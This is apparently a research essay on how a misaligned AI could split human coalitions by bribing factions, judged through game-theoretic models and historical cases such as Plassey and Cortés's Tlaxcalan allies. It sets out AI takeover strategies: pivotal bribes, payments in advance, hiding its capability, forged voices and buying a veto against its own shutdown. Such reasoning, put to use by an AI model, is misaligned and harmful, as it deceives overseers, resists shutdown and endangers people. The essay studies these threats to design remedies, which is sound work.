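States have long tried to split coalitions with selective concessions, which international relations scholars call a wedge strategy. The successful case in Timothy Crawford's *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939. That summer, Britain and France were negotiating with Moscow for an alliance against Germany. Germany offered Moscow a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that assigned eastern Poland and much of the Baltic region to the Soviet sphere. The Soviet government signed on 23 August, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later.

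Britain and France could hardly have matched Germany's offer to the Soviet Union, because the territory belonged to other states, including Poland, which both had promised to defend. An AI would have a similar advantage whenever it offered one faction something at another's expense, since a human alliance that includes the second faction cannot make the same offer without that faction's consent. The Soviet gain was short-lived, because Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941.

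In a 2018 article, Yasuhiro Izumikawa studied a failed Soviet attempt to split Japan from the United States in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union offered to return Shikotan and the Habomai islands, which it had occupied in 1945, as part of a peace treaty. Closer relations with the Soviet Union might have loosened Japan's alliance with the United States. In August 1956 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned Japan that if it conceded two larger islands to the Soviet Union, the United States might keep Okinawa. Japan and the Soviet Union restored diplomatic relations that October, but they never signed a peace treaty, and Japan remained an American ally.

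The United States could withhold something Japan wanted more than what the Soviet Union was offering. In 1939 neither Britain nor France had that kind of leverage over Moscow. Two cases that scholars chose can't show how often attempts to split an alliance succeed, but they suggest that an alliance resists them better if each member already depends on the others for something valuable.

### Which remedy defeats which offer

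| Remedy | Rush to sell | Signing in turn | Pivotal bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking before answering | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Disclosing the offers | Helps if fears of a sale are false | Helps only before A signs | Does little alone |
| Rewards for reporting and refusing | Work above the AI's offer | Have to cover A's extra gain | Work cheaply at first |
| A binding pact against separate deals | Works | Works if it comes first | Works |
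| Compensation for the most tempted | Rarely needed | Works if B can outbid the AI | Gives way to rewards for all |
| Penalties for selling | Work above the AI's offer | Work if large enough | Work even if small, at first |
| Limits on what an AI may own | Reduce the offer | Reduce the offer | Can make the promise empty |

**Talking before answering** helps prevent a rush to sell. Both states prefer joint refusal, and neither gains by breaking a promise to refuse if the other keeps it, so they need no court to enforce the promise. Rasmusen and colleagues likewise thought exclusion unlikely where customers can communicate easily. The AI can respond by paying only the first state to sell. A state that plans to sell then has a reason to urge the other to refuse, which makes its assurances less credible. The AI can also set deadlines of minutes and imitate officials' voices, so ministers would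 need a way to reach each other that it cannot forge or block.

Talking to each other helps the states much less against unequal offers. When the AI signs the states in turn, A gets more from the AI than its share of a human victory, so it has no reason to listen to B. With pivotal bribes, voting yes remains each state's best choice however much they talk. Landeo and Spier (2009), in an experiment also called *Naked Exclusion*, found that communication between buyers made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. When the seller could discriminate, it responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers, and discrimination made exclusion more likely.

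Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, found that a ban on unequal contracts typically reduces the waste. The ban matters when people become more eager to deal as others do so, and has little or no effect when they become less eager. An AI will not obey such a ban, but the factions could produce a similar effect by pooling what they receive. In the example where the AI signs the states in turn, A and B would share 53 and get 26.5 each, so A would refuse. But A would have to hand over 24.5 to B, which would no longer have the power to insist on it.

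**Disclosing secret offers** can calm a rush to sell if A wrongly believes that B is negotiating, and it can alert B to a real offer in time for a counter-bid. But publicity can also help the AI. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) found that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when everyone can see them. They cannot succeed as an equilibrium when offers are private and recipients hold "passive" beliefs, meaning that an unexpected offer does not change what a recipient thinks the others were offered. B accepts 2 only because it knows or guesses that the AI has bought A. An AI would therefore want to keep its approach to A secret and announce the signed deal to B. Governments would need to report offers when they receive them, because reporting A's deal after it is signed would make B more willing to accept its own offer.

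**Rewards for reporting** give a faction a reason to disclose an offer in time. They work best against pivotal bribes, which rely on tokens. If the alliance paid 2 to every state that reported the AI's offer and voted no, doing so would be worth 1 more than voting yes in every row of the table. The AI could raise its tokens, but it would have to pay them to every state whose vote it wanted. Against a rush to sell, the alliance would have to offer more than 10 and pay it even if the other state sold.

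Competition authorities use a related method against cartels when they waive penalties for the first member to confess. Rewards for reporting can also persuade an insider to come forward, such as a minister whom the AI has offered a private payment. But they encourage false reports from factions that want the money or want to discredit a rival. An AI could also send thousands of sham offers to make real ones hard to recognise.

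**Agreements to make no separate peace** formally oblige allies to refuse separate offers. Britain, France and Russia signed one in London on 5 September 1914, but Russia left the war after the government that signed it had fallen. Germany helped Lenin travel home from exile in April 1917, and the Bolsheviks, who took power that autumn, signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in March 1918. An AI could likewise help a party that promised to repudiate the alliance, perhaps more easily than it could win over the government in office.

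On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations, in which each promised not to make a separate armistice or peace with the enemies. The main Allies kept that promise until Germany and Japan surrendered. They had other reasons to keep fighting, so it is hard to say how much the promise contributed. A similar agreement signed by Britain and France in March 1940 lasted about twelve weeks before France, facing defeat, sought an armistice.

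A pact to refuse the AI's offers is most useful before the AI makes its first one. The pact can work without enforcement against a rush to sell, because it makes each state more confident that the other will refuse. When the AI signs the states in turn, A gains by breaking the pact, so B needs some way to hold A to it. Dal Bó found that pivotal bribes are no longer nearly free once voters can collude, but informal promises do not amount to collusion.

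**Compensation for the most tempted faction** counters the good offer that the AI makes to A before turning to B. If A signed, B would be left with 1, so B would give up as much as 49 of its 50 to keep A in the alliance. A could then have 99, which the AI cannot match because it has to leave 1 for B and something for itself. But the AI can then bid for B instead, so the alliance still has to meet the condition for outbidding the AI. Compensation also gives every faction a reason to pretend that it is tempted.

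**Penalties** make a sale less profitable. If the AI offers 10, a penalty of 15 makes refusal A's best choice even if A expects B to sell. But the AI could then offer 30. Because the prize is 100, only a penalty of about 100 would deter a frightened state at every price the AI could pay. If the AI needs both states and signs them in turn, a penalty of 25 on each is enough, because both signatures would cost it at least 101, more than the prize.

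The greater weakness is that nobody may be left to collect the penalty. A state that helps the AI win has little to fear from the courts or sanctions of the side that lost. The punishment has to come before the AI's victory, for example through reserves that A has deposited with several other countries and would forfeit as soon as it made a deal. But an AI that can break into banks could gain access to those deposits.

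Even a small penalty defeats the original pivotal bribes, as long as it falls on the vote itself rather than the outcome. Dal Bó's examples of such a penalty are a troubled conscience and the anger of constituents who see how their representative voted. Public voting makes that anger possible, but it also lets the briber check whether the people it bribed voted as agreed. Dal Bó concluded that votes should be secret when voters care mainly about the decision, and public when they care more about how their own vote looks.

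A unanimity rule prevents this trick. If the AI needed all three states' consent to keep its data centres, every yes vote would be pivotal and the AI would owe 93. The same rule is dangerous when the vote is on shutting the AI down, because the AI then needs to buy only one veto.

**Limits on what an AI may own** reduce what it can pay in advance. They can also undermine pivotal bribes. The AI expects to pay only 3, but it would owe 62 if exactly two states voted yes, and a state that knew the AI had less would have reason to doubt the promise. Governments could cap the money and computing power that AI systems control, and require each account to have a named person responsible for it. But human helpers can hold property on an AI's behalf, and no cap on property prevents the AI from giving weapons designs or B's secrets to A, or promising A a share of the world after its victory.

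## Whether the AI's promises can be believed

Once the AI has won with A's help, it no longer needs A, and A may have no way to make it keep its promises. No court can enforce their agreement, and the AI may by then control the weapons and data centres that A could have used against it. The value to A of any share of the prize promised for after the victory therefore depends on the promise-keeping probability, q, which is the chance A assigns to the AI handing over what it promised.

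### Why a partner that grows stronger may not pay

A promise can be worthless even if the AI is sincere when it makes it. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) uses this problem to explain why states fight even when both would prefer some settlement to a costly war. In its model, one state is about to grow stronger than its neighbour. It would like to promise to keep to today's terms, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the neighbour will have to give in. The neighbour foresees this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, even if it expects no invasion, to avoid having to accept worse terms later. Better information would not help, because both states already understand each other's aims and strength perfectly.

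Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict. Two sides divide a flow of benefits, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can use force to secure a share, which destroys part of the total, and their relative strength changes over time. Let V be the value of everything they have to divide, M1 and M2 what each side could secure by force today, M1′ what side 1 could secure in the next period, and δ the discount factor. Bargaining breaks down if

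δM1′ − M1 > V − (M1 + M2).

The left-hand side measures how far power shifts towards side 1, and the right-hand side is what the two sides save by not fighting. If fighting destroys a fifth of the total and both sides are patient, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in side 1's chance of winning is enough to cause a war. Side 1 cannot prevent the war by promising more, because everybody knows it will never settle for less than it could take by force.

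The same reasoning limits what the AI can promise A. Suppose the two are equally strong when they attack B, but the AI then takes over B's computers and becomes twice as strong as A. Under the contest function with k = 2, the AI's chance of beating A rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If a war between them would destroy a fifth of the prize, the AI could expect to get 64 by fighting, so it would leave A at most 36. A and the AI had only an 80 per cent chance of beating B, so the promise was worth about 29 when A chose sides. That is below A's floor of 40, so A should have refused.

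The players in these models keep a promise only when doing so benefits them. An AI might keep one anyway because of its training or goals, but A's ministers can neither count on this nor rule it out. The way human conquerors treated their local allies offers some indirect evidence, but the ministers still have to guess at q.

### How much trust a deal requires

In the same example, where the AI is as strong as one state, A's floor is 40 and the AI's ceiling is 60. The ceiling is a promised share of 75 multiplied by the partners' 80 per cent chance of winning. If A puts the probability that the AI will keep its promise at q, the offer is worth 60q to A, so A should accept only if q is at least 40/60, or two thirds.

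The AI cannot solve this problem by promising more. An AI that intended to keep its promise would do better to fight alone than to give A more than 75, so a promise of 90 would be a sign of bad faith.

Payment in advance works better. Suppose that the AI hands over u before the fighting and that A keeps it whatever happens. The AI can then promise another 60 − u in expected terms, and A should accept if

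q ≥ (40 − u) / (60 − u).

| Paid in advance (u) | Expected value of the promise, if kept | Lowest acceptable q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 67% |
| 10 | 50 | 60% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 30 | 30 | 33% |
| 40 | 20 | 0% |

The threshold falls further if the AI gives up less by making the advance than A gains from it. Weapons designs might be worth 20 to A and reduce the AI's payoff by only 5. The AI could then still promise 55, and A would need a q of only 36 per cent.

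These figures depend on A keeping the advance. A can spend money or use up medicines before the war is over, but a victorious AI could take back territory or machines, which makes them less convincing as advances. If a dishonest AI would take back an advance of 20 as soon as it won, the lowest acceptable q would rise from 50 to 64 per cent.

### How an AI might make its promises credible

An advance is risky for the AI, because A could take the payment and still side with B. After receiving 20, A can still get 40 from the human alliance, and the AI has only 40 left to offer, so A would change sides only if it were completely certain of being paid the rest. The AI would therefore want to pay in instalments, each in return for something A could not undo.

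Small steps could also make A's concessions easier to obtain. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which each piece of territory that one state gives up makes its rival stronger. The rival can obtain one concession after another without a war if each shifts the balance only slightly, but war comes when a single concession would shift it sharply. An AI that asked for one data centre at a time might therefore get further than one that asked for twenty at once. But a small request can arouse suspicion. The Winter War began after Finland refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union. Fearon notes that the Finns refused partly because they did not trust Stalin to stop there.

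An advance does not prove that the AI is honest, because a dishonest AI can match any advance that an honest one would make. A's help raises the AI's chance of winning from 20 to 80 per cent, and a dishonest AI intends to keep the whole prize, so it could hand over up to 60 beforehand without expecting to lose by the deal. The advance lowers the q that A needs but gives A no reason to raise its estimate of q.

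A could instead insist on keeping enough weapons, or enough control over the AI's electricity supply, to punish cheating. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the AI promises A 50 after the victory, and a war between the partners would destroy a fifth of the prize. The AI has no reason to cheat if A's chance of winning that war is at least 37.5 per cent. But if A's chance is above 62.5 per cent, A can expect more than 50 from attacking the AI. The power that lets A punish the AI also lets A betray it, so the AI would have to give A enough power to deter cheating but not enough to make betrayal worthwhile.

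Medieval kings faced a similar difficulty. They were short of coin, so they rewarded supporters with land. The political scientist Jack Paine describes how these grants created a hereditary nobility whose wealth and armies the kings could not control.

Speed makes the balance harder to achieve. In the example, no division is safe from attack if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. An AI that can launch a cyber attack in seconds and an ally ready to cut the AI's power would both have a strong reason to strike first.

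The AI might do better to give several allies joint power over it. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) argues that absolute leaders who answer to no third party can credibly recruit only limited support, and that a leader does better by organizing supporters into a court that could bring about his downfall. An AI with several allied states could let each of them inspect its payments to the others, so that cheating one would turn them all against it. The arrangement would last only as long as the allies could defeat the AI together. The AI could also try to buy off some of them, as the ruler does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of kleptocracy.

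Hostages would let A punish the AI without an army. The AI could hand A something it values, which A could destroy if the AI didn't pay. If the AI owes A 50, it would save 50 by cheating, so the hostage must be worth more than 50 to the AI. A copy of the AI would be a poor hostage because other copies would survive. A large data centre would be harder to replace, but A would have to be able to reach it after the AI had won. During the war, A could also threaten to hand the data centre to B unless the AI paid more.

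The AI may want a reputation for keeping its promises, so that others will join it. This gives it a reason to keep its promise to A while it still needs other allies. But suppose it needs A, then C, then D, and everybody knows D is the last. The AI needs no more allies after D, so D does not expect it to keep its promise. Keeping its promise to C will then not win over D, so C cannot expect it to do so either, and the same reasoning applies to A. Reputation gives the AI a stronger reason to keep its promises if nobody knows which ally will be the last, or if it expects to meet other powerful AIs later.

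A also cannot rely on the prospect of future dealings between the two of them. Repeated dealings normally discourage cheating because the victim can retaliate next time. But Fearon compares such a relationship to one between two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, which would leave the victim unable to retaliate.

Unlike a human conqueror, an AI could let A inspect its code. But A would have to understand the code, which even AI developers cannot yet do reliably. Thompson (2026) notes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that designers cannot reliably detect when and why even rudimentary systems will pursue particular subgoals. A would also have to confirm that the AI it inspected was the one in charge, and that it would not later drop its commitment or build a successor that lacked it.

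Even an honest AI might be replaced by less honest versions of itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. If honest variants give half of their resources to humans, variants that give nothing will spread unless their expected penalty is at least half of what they own. If a variant loses everything when caught, monitors have to catch at least half of the variants that give nothing to stop them from spreading.

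Mohseni also considers devices that would bind an AI to future terms. Such a device has to keep binding the AI even though the AI may later outthink whoever enforces it. The terms must also be negotiated, and humans will get better ones while they still have leverage. A would have to insist on the device before giving any help.

A promise is easiest to believe when the promiser gives up little by keeping it. An AI whose goals required only 30 of the 100 could give A 50 and still meet them. But A cannot observe the AI's goals, and a greedy AI would also claim to want little. Fearon found in his bargaining model that a statement conveys nothing if the speaker can make it without sacrifice or risk, because the speaker will say whatever brings the best terms. Even an AI with modest goals might keep A's share as insurance against future threats.

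### Two models of a much stronger AI

Thompson's paper gives a more hopeful account of what a victorious AI would do. It assumes an AI that is far stronger than humans, wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc, which humans own, and it can buy it or take it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

If humans can impose a sanction that costs them less than the theft would, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong for sanctions but humans can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes only part of the zinc so that they will stay. If they cannot leave, the AI still has an interest in their future output, because people who lose everything will produce less. Let S be what it gets by taking everything now, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets per period from a moderate tax. The AI prefers the tax if

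δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose the AI could either take 100 now and 20 a year afterwards, or collect a tax of 50 every year. It would choose the tax if it valued next year's income at 62.5 per cent or more of this year's. Thompson expects a digital AI with no natural lifespan to be more patient than that.

In the last version, the AI can deal with the humans only once. The humans can protect themselves by producing only what they need to survive, since the AI cannot steal goods that do not yet exist. A patient enough AI will then pay in advance for future production. According to Thompson, the worst outcome therefore occurs only if the humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

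Avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard for a faction that has been promised half the world. Thompson acknowledges that the same logic applies to a slave owner who feeds and educates slaves so that they produce more. This logic also gives the AI no reason to favour the humans who helped it. A patient AI would tax A's people and B's people at the same rate if they were equally productive. By helping to defeat B, A may even remove two of the model's protections, because only the human alliance could impose sanctions and B's territory may have been the only refuge.

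Trading on credit suits A better, because if the AI will need A's labour for years, A can demand payment before each year's work. This works only while the AI still needs human labour. Thompson expects that it will, because even an AI that is better than humans at everything might prefer to spend its own effort on harder problems.

Mohseni examines what happens as that need disappears. The model has one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The AI is fully productive only if humans receive enough to keep working. Without their help, it can produce only a fraction θ of its full output. Suppose that humans need a share of at least x_w to keep working and x_h to be as well off as they were before AI existed. An AI that does not care about humans can then have a mutually beneficial deal with them only if

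θ < 1 − (the larger of x_w and x_h).

If humans need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, for example, a deal that gives them that much is possible only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. The AI's general capability doesn't affect this condition, because it increases the value of human help and the value of working without humans in the same proportion. Even when a good deal is possible, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give humans only what keeps them working or what they could get if negotiations failed, whichever is greater.

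Humans can also gain leverage by being able to damage the AI. For this to work on an AI that no longer needs them at all, the AI must stand to lose more from the damage than from giving them the share they require. The same damage matters less to the AI as its output grows.

Once humans have neither kind of leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Let κ be the AI's output per unit of resources and b the humans' welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in the model's units. The weight that the AI gives to human welfare then has to be at least

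κx_h / (κx_h + b).

If humans need a tenth of the resources, this minimum weight is about 14 per cent when κ is 1 and 94 per cent when κ is 100. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units of measurement. The minimum weight approaches 100 per cent only if the AI's appetite for resources is insatiable.

The paper assumes that a more capable AI will depend less on humans, have more bargaining power, and be able to do humans more harm if negotiations fail. Thompson's model has no such trend, which explains much of the difference between the two papers. If the AI continues to need human output, self-interest restrains it, but only until machines can do the work.

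Both models mainly treat humans as one party, but Mohseni adds a result about rival groups that applies directly to A. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that alone controls something essential, such as the supply of chips, can do well until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about that group at all. Other humans start to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

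A state that helps the AI defeat a rival has more reason to expect the AI to keep its promises if the rival's assets could not replace its own. A state with ordinary data centres would lose its leverage as soon as the AI captured the rival's. A state that controlled the only factories able to make advanced chips could rationally trust the AI for longer. If the rival also had such factories, the state would gain by helping the AI destroy them, because the AI would then have no other supplier.

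Timing is another difficulty for A. In Mohseni's model, humans stop the AI's development if they expect their terms to get worse. A cannot do this alone if other factions will continue to supply the AI, and A might not recognise the right moment. If humans would stop an AI they knew was highly capable, even a well-disposed AI may have reason to hide its capability. An AI courting A would have a similar reason to look weak, because A would find a partner it expects to control more trustworthy.

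### Whether distrust protects humanity

If no faction believed the AI's promises, it could bid only with what it already had. This would be a considerable protection, because the largest thing it has to offer is a share of the future. But a faction may accept a deal without trusting the AI very much.

A desperate faction needs little trust in the AI to accept its offer, but weakness alone doesn't lower the trust needed. In the earlier example, where A has a third of B's strength, A's floor is only 20, but its help is worth only 30 to the AI, so A still needs a q of two thirds. The threshold falls if A's prospects get worse while its help stays as valuable. In a rush to sell, where the AI needs only one state, A might be 90 per cent sure that B is about to accept. Refusing would then be worth only 5 to A, so a promise of 40 would be worth accepting at a q of one in eight.

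A faction doesn't need to trust the AI if the advance covers its floor. For a whole state, that may take more than the AI can give. It is much easier to cover the floor of leaders who expect to lose power soon, which is 4 for them personally. The AI can give them slightly more than that up front, without having to promise anything.

Some factions may also overestimate q. The AI needs to convince only one faction whose choice changes the outcome. If ten such factions judge independently and each has a one in ten chance of putting q above two thirds, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. Excessive caution among the others would not make up for that mistake. Governments that shared their evidence would be less likely to make such a mistake alone, although they might all make the same one. Volunteers in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments were poor judges of whether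 an AI was telling the truth, and an AI would probably put more effort into deceiving a government.

A also has to decide how far it trusts B. Its floor of 40 assumes that B will share the prize after a human victory. If A thinks B is only 50 per cent likely to share, and expects nothing otherwise, its floor drops to 20 and it will accept the AI's offer at a q of one third. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the AI compared with B. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to human states and claims that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. A state that expects B to win that race has little reason to believe B's promises about dividing the future.

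The rival may even be a party in the same country. In another of Powell's models, a government chooses war because it fears losing office in peacetime. Suppose that a settlement would give the country 70, while a war would give it an 80 per cent chance of winning 80. The country as a whole should prefer the settlement, because the war is worth only 64 to it. But suppose whoever is in office controls nine tenths of the country's resources, and the government has a 50 per cent chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. The government can then expect 35 from the settlement and 52 from the war. The opposition would promise the government a larger share in return for peace, but it could break that promise once it was in power. An AI that offered to keep A's ministers in office could tempt them in the same way, even if they thought it no more honest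 than the opposition.

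## Outsiders who conquered with local allies

In the early sixteenth century, small Spanish and Portuguese expeditions defeated much larger states, often with local allies. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three such expeditions that an AI with a tiny share of the world's resources and only moderately better technology and strategy could take over the world.

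Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and overthrew an empire of several million people in little more than two years. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He took the emperor hostage at a meeting, later killed him, and ruled through Inca allies while he put down rebellions. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513, in Kokotajlo's account, he had carried out a plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, although his attack on Aden that year failed.

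Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from Paul Christiano and from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. As he summarised it, anyone who wants to take over the world needs more power than everyone else combined, and so must either start as strong as a great power or grow much faster than the rest of the world. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start by defeating one weak rival, then use the allies gained from each victory in the next battle.

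### Why Tlaxcala joined Cortés

Tlaxcala was a confederation of four small states east of Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (the people usually called Aztecs). Estimates of its population in 1519 range from 150,000, in Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*, to 650,000, in Ocon's *La República de Los Indios* (2024). The Mexica had blockaded it, cutting off imports such as salt. According to Ocon, it had also lost the city of Cholula to them in 1517 and had to pay them tribute.

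In August 1519, envoys from Cempoala, a coastal town that had already joined Cortés, proposed that Tlaxcala ally with him too. Tlaxcala's council disagreed. Maxixcatzin, one of the four rulers, wanted to accept. Another ruler, Xicotencatl, and his son of the same name feared that the Spaniards were allies of the Mexica or would become new rivals. A third ruler suggested offering friendship and attacking anyway. Ocon explains that if the attack failed, Tlaxcala could blame it on other groups and accept the alliance.

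The attack failed. The younger Xicotencatl came to Cortés with about fifty nobles and asked him to pardon their "past errors", according to Cortés's letter, which Fitch (2004) reprints in *Cortes meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala chief*. Tlaxcala had learned from the fighting that the Spaniards were hard to destroy and would be useful against the Mexica.

By two estimates, Spaniards made up about 2 per cent or less of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall, in a chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), count about 500 Spaniards and at least 24,000 indigenous allies at the siege. Kokotajlo gives about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The totals are uncertain, partly because many sources count only captains, each of whom led either 200 or 400 men.

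Tlaxcala had a chance to abandon its alliance with the Spaniards in the summer of 1520, when the Mexica drove them out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses and the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Colonial chronicles describe Mexica envoys bringing gifts and offering peace if the Tlaxcalans would turn on the Spaniards. The younger Xicotencatl favoured the offer, but the council refused it. After decades of war, Tlaxcala had little reason to believe that the Mexica would leave it in peace once the Spaniards were gone.

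The Tlaxcalans later claimed that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the spoils and control over neighbouring cities. Susan Schroeder cautions in her introduction to *Indian Conquistadors* that historians have not yet established whether he promised all of this. Tlaxcala did fare better than most Indigenous states. The Spanish king pledged in 1535 to respect its autonomy, and, unlike elsewhere, the Crown did not divide its people's labour and tribute among individual conquistadors. A council of Tlaxcala's own nobles governed it until Spanish rule ended three centuries later.

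But Tlaxcala still owed the Crown tribute in maize and kept supplying soldiers, and epidemics killed much of its population. In a 1567 letter, Tlaxcalans put the number who had fought in Spanish conquests across the region at 20,000. They had to keep defending their privileges, as the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* shows with a collection of royal grants from 1732 to 1808. Other allies gained less from helping. The authorities of Xochimilco, which claimed to have sent 12,000 men to the siege, told the king that more than 1,100 of its warriors had left on later campaigns and none had come back.

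### What Mir Jafar agreed to at Plassey

The British conquest of Bengal began with a bargain between a foreign company and a few men at court. Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab, or ruler, of Bengal in 1756 and seized Calcutta, the English East India Company's main settlement there. Robert Clive retook it for the Company in January 1757. By then several powerful people wanted to be rid of the nawab, including the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers, and Mir Jafar, a general whom the nawab had removed as army paymaster.

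Historians disagree about who approached whom. P. J. Marshall's *Bengal: The British Bridgehead* (1987) stresses the quarrels at court that drew the British in. Sushil Chaudhury, in *The Prelude to Empire* (2000), argues that the British took the lead and that the plot would have failed without them.

Mir Jafar signed a secret agreement in early June. Once he was nawab, he would pay the Company 10 million rupees for its losses at Calcutta and the city's European, Indian and Armenian residents another 7.7 million. He would also exclude the French from Bengal and give the Company land around Calcutta. The British forces and officials would also receive gifts. In return, the Company would use its troops to make him nawab and help him against his enemies afterwards.

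The Company dealt less honestly with Omichund, a merchant who threatened to reveal the plot unless he received a share of the treasury. Clive had two copies of the agreement drawn up, and only the false copy, which Omichund saw, included his reward. Admiral Charles Watson refused to sign the false copy, so the British forged his signature. Omichund kept the plot secret but did not receive the promised share.

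The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the nawab had perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar's letters had been so vague that two days earlier most of Clive's officers had voted against advancing. During the battle, Mir Jafar and his fellow conspirators kept most of the nawab's army out of the fighting. After a cannon shot killed the nawab's most loyal general, the nawab begged Mir Jafar for help, and Mir Jafar advised him to withdraw for the day. The British attacked during the withdrawal and won, with about 20 of their men killed.

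Mir Jafar had not openly joined the British either. When his troops moved closer, British gunners did not recognise them and opened fire. If the nawab had won, Mir Jafar could still have claimed to be loyal. An AI that asked a general only to hold back could leave him able to make the same claim, and investigators might struggle to tell whether he had betrayed his side or was just being cautious.

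Clive put Mir Jafar on the throne within a week. But the treasury held less than the conspirators expected, and Mir Jafar could not pay his debts. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it three rich districts. Mir Qasim then fell out with the Company over its traders' privileges, and in 1763 the Company went to war with him and restored Mir Jafar. He died in 1765, a few months before the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenue.

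### Why one ally did better than the other

| | Tlaxcala | Mir Jafar |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation value | Continued blockade by the Mexica | An insecure position under a hostile nawab |
| The outsider's offer | Help against the Mexica, and perhaps freedom from tribute and control of other cities | The throne, and protection afterwards |
| What the outsider wanted | Soldiers, food and a refuge | Inaction in the battle, then money and land |
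| What the ally received | Limited self-government for about 300 years | Three years on the throne, and a second reign under tighter British control |

Tlaxcala and Mir Jafar each had a low reservation value because of a local rival, and each allied with an outsider too weak to win alone. Tlaxcala's whole community was in danger, while Mir Jafar sought a private reward and gave away what largely belonged to Bengal. His case resembles the minister who sells a state's veto to an AI.

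Tlaxcala probably fared better than Mir Jafar more because it was harder to replace than because the Spaniards were honest. The Spaniards needed Tlaxcalan soldiers, and later settlers, for decades. The Company needed a nawab, but it could replace Mir Jafar once another member of his family offered more. Tlaxcala could also appeal to a king who had his own reasons to restrain the conquistadors. After an AI's victory, its allies would have no comparable authority to appeal to unless other powers survived that could still put pressure on it.

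Kokotajlo's essay originally claimed that the Spanish betrayed their native allies and broke their treaties. In the version cross-posted from AI Impacts to the forum LessWrong, he added that he was no longer sure this was true. Tlaxcala's history supports his doubt. Its people lost their independence, but by Cortés's account they had agreed to become subjects of the Spanish king.

### Who was using whom

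Oudijk and Restall doubt that the Spaniards were as fully in command as their chronicles suggest. They call the conflict the Spanish-Mexica war, and point out that the Spaniards depended completely on native warriors, who always outnumbered them. They also suggest that the campaigns followed patterns set by the Mexica's own earlier conquests. Some allies made conquests on their own. According to a petition by his grandson, a ruler named Matzatzin took as many as twenty towns for the Spanish king before Tenochtitlan fell. The grandson was asking for relief from tribute, so he had a motive to exaggerate, but about thirty witnesses supported his account.

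On this view, the Spaniards joined a war among indigenous states, and Tlaxcala used Cortés against the Mexica as much as he used Tlaxcala. This weakens Kokotajlo's suggestion that superior cunning explains the outcome. But Oudijk and Restall also warn against forgetting that the Spaniards started the war and ultimately benefited from it. Their account is no more reassuring about AI, because factions could approach an AI themselves, each confident of using it against a rival, and the AI could end up in control without having planned every step. Kokotajlo imagines something similar, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

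J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) questions how much Europeans conquered and argues that they had no general military superiority over the powers of Asia and Africa before the late eighteenth century. They held ports and sea routes, relied on local partners and often deferred to local rulers. A reader of Kokotajlo's post used the book to argue that the conquistadors had controlled far less than their propaganda claimed. Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the locals lost their last realistic chance to expel the invaders, even if full control took another century. That is a sensible test for an AI takeover too, but it is hard to apply to the Portuguese because the great land empires of Asia mostly had no pressing need to expel them.

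### Disease and the failures

Matthew Barnett and other readers raised the objection that troubled Kokotajlo most. They argued that European diseases were the main reason the conquerors won. The defeat of an army whose chain of command has collapsed in an epidemic is weak evidence of how an intact army would fare. Kokotajlo answered that disease had not helped Afonso, and that even with 90 per cent fewer people, the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett thought a society that had lost nine tenths of its people would hardly be a functioning civilisation.

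Kokotajlo at first conceded the point in part by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption, at least". He added in the discussion that ordinary civil wars and rebellions could be disruptive enough. He withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests, but it seems worth keeping for Pizarro. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a later essay that also treats Pizarro's conquest as a warning about AI, attributes his success in part to both the civil war and disease.

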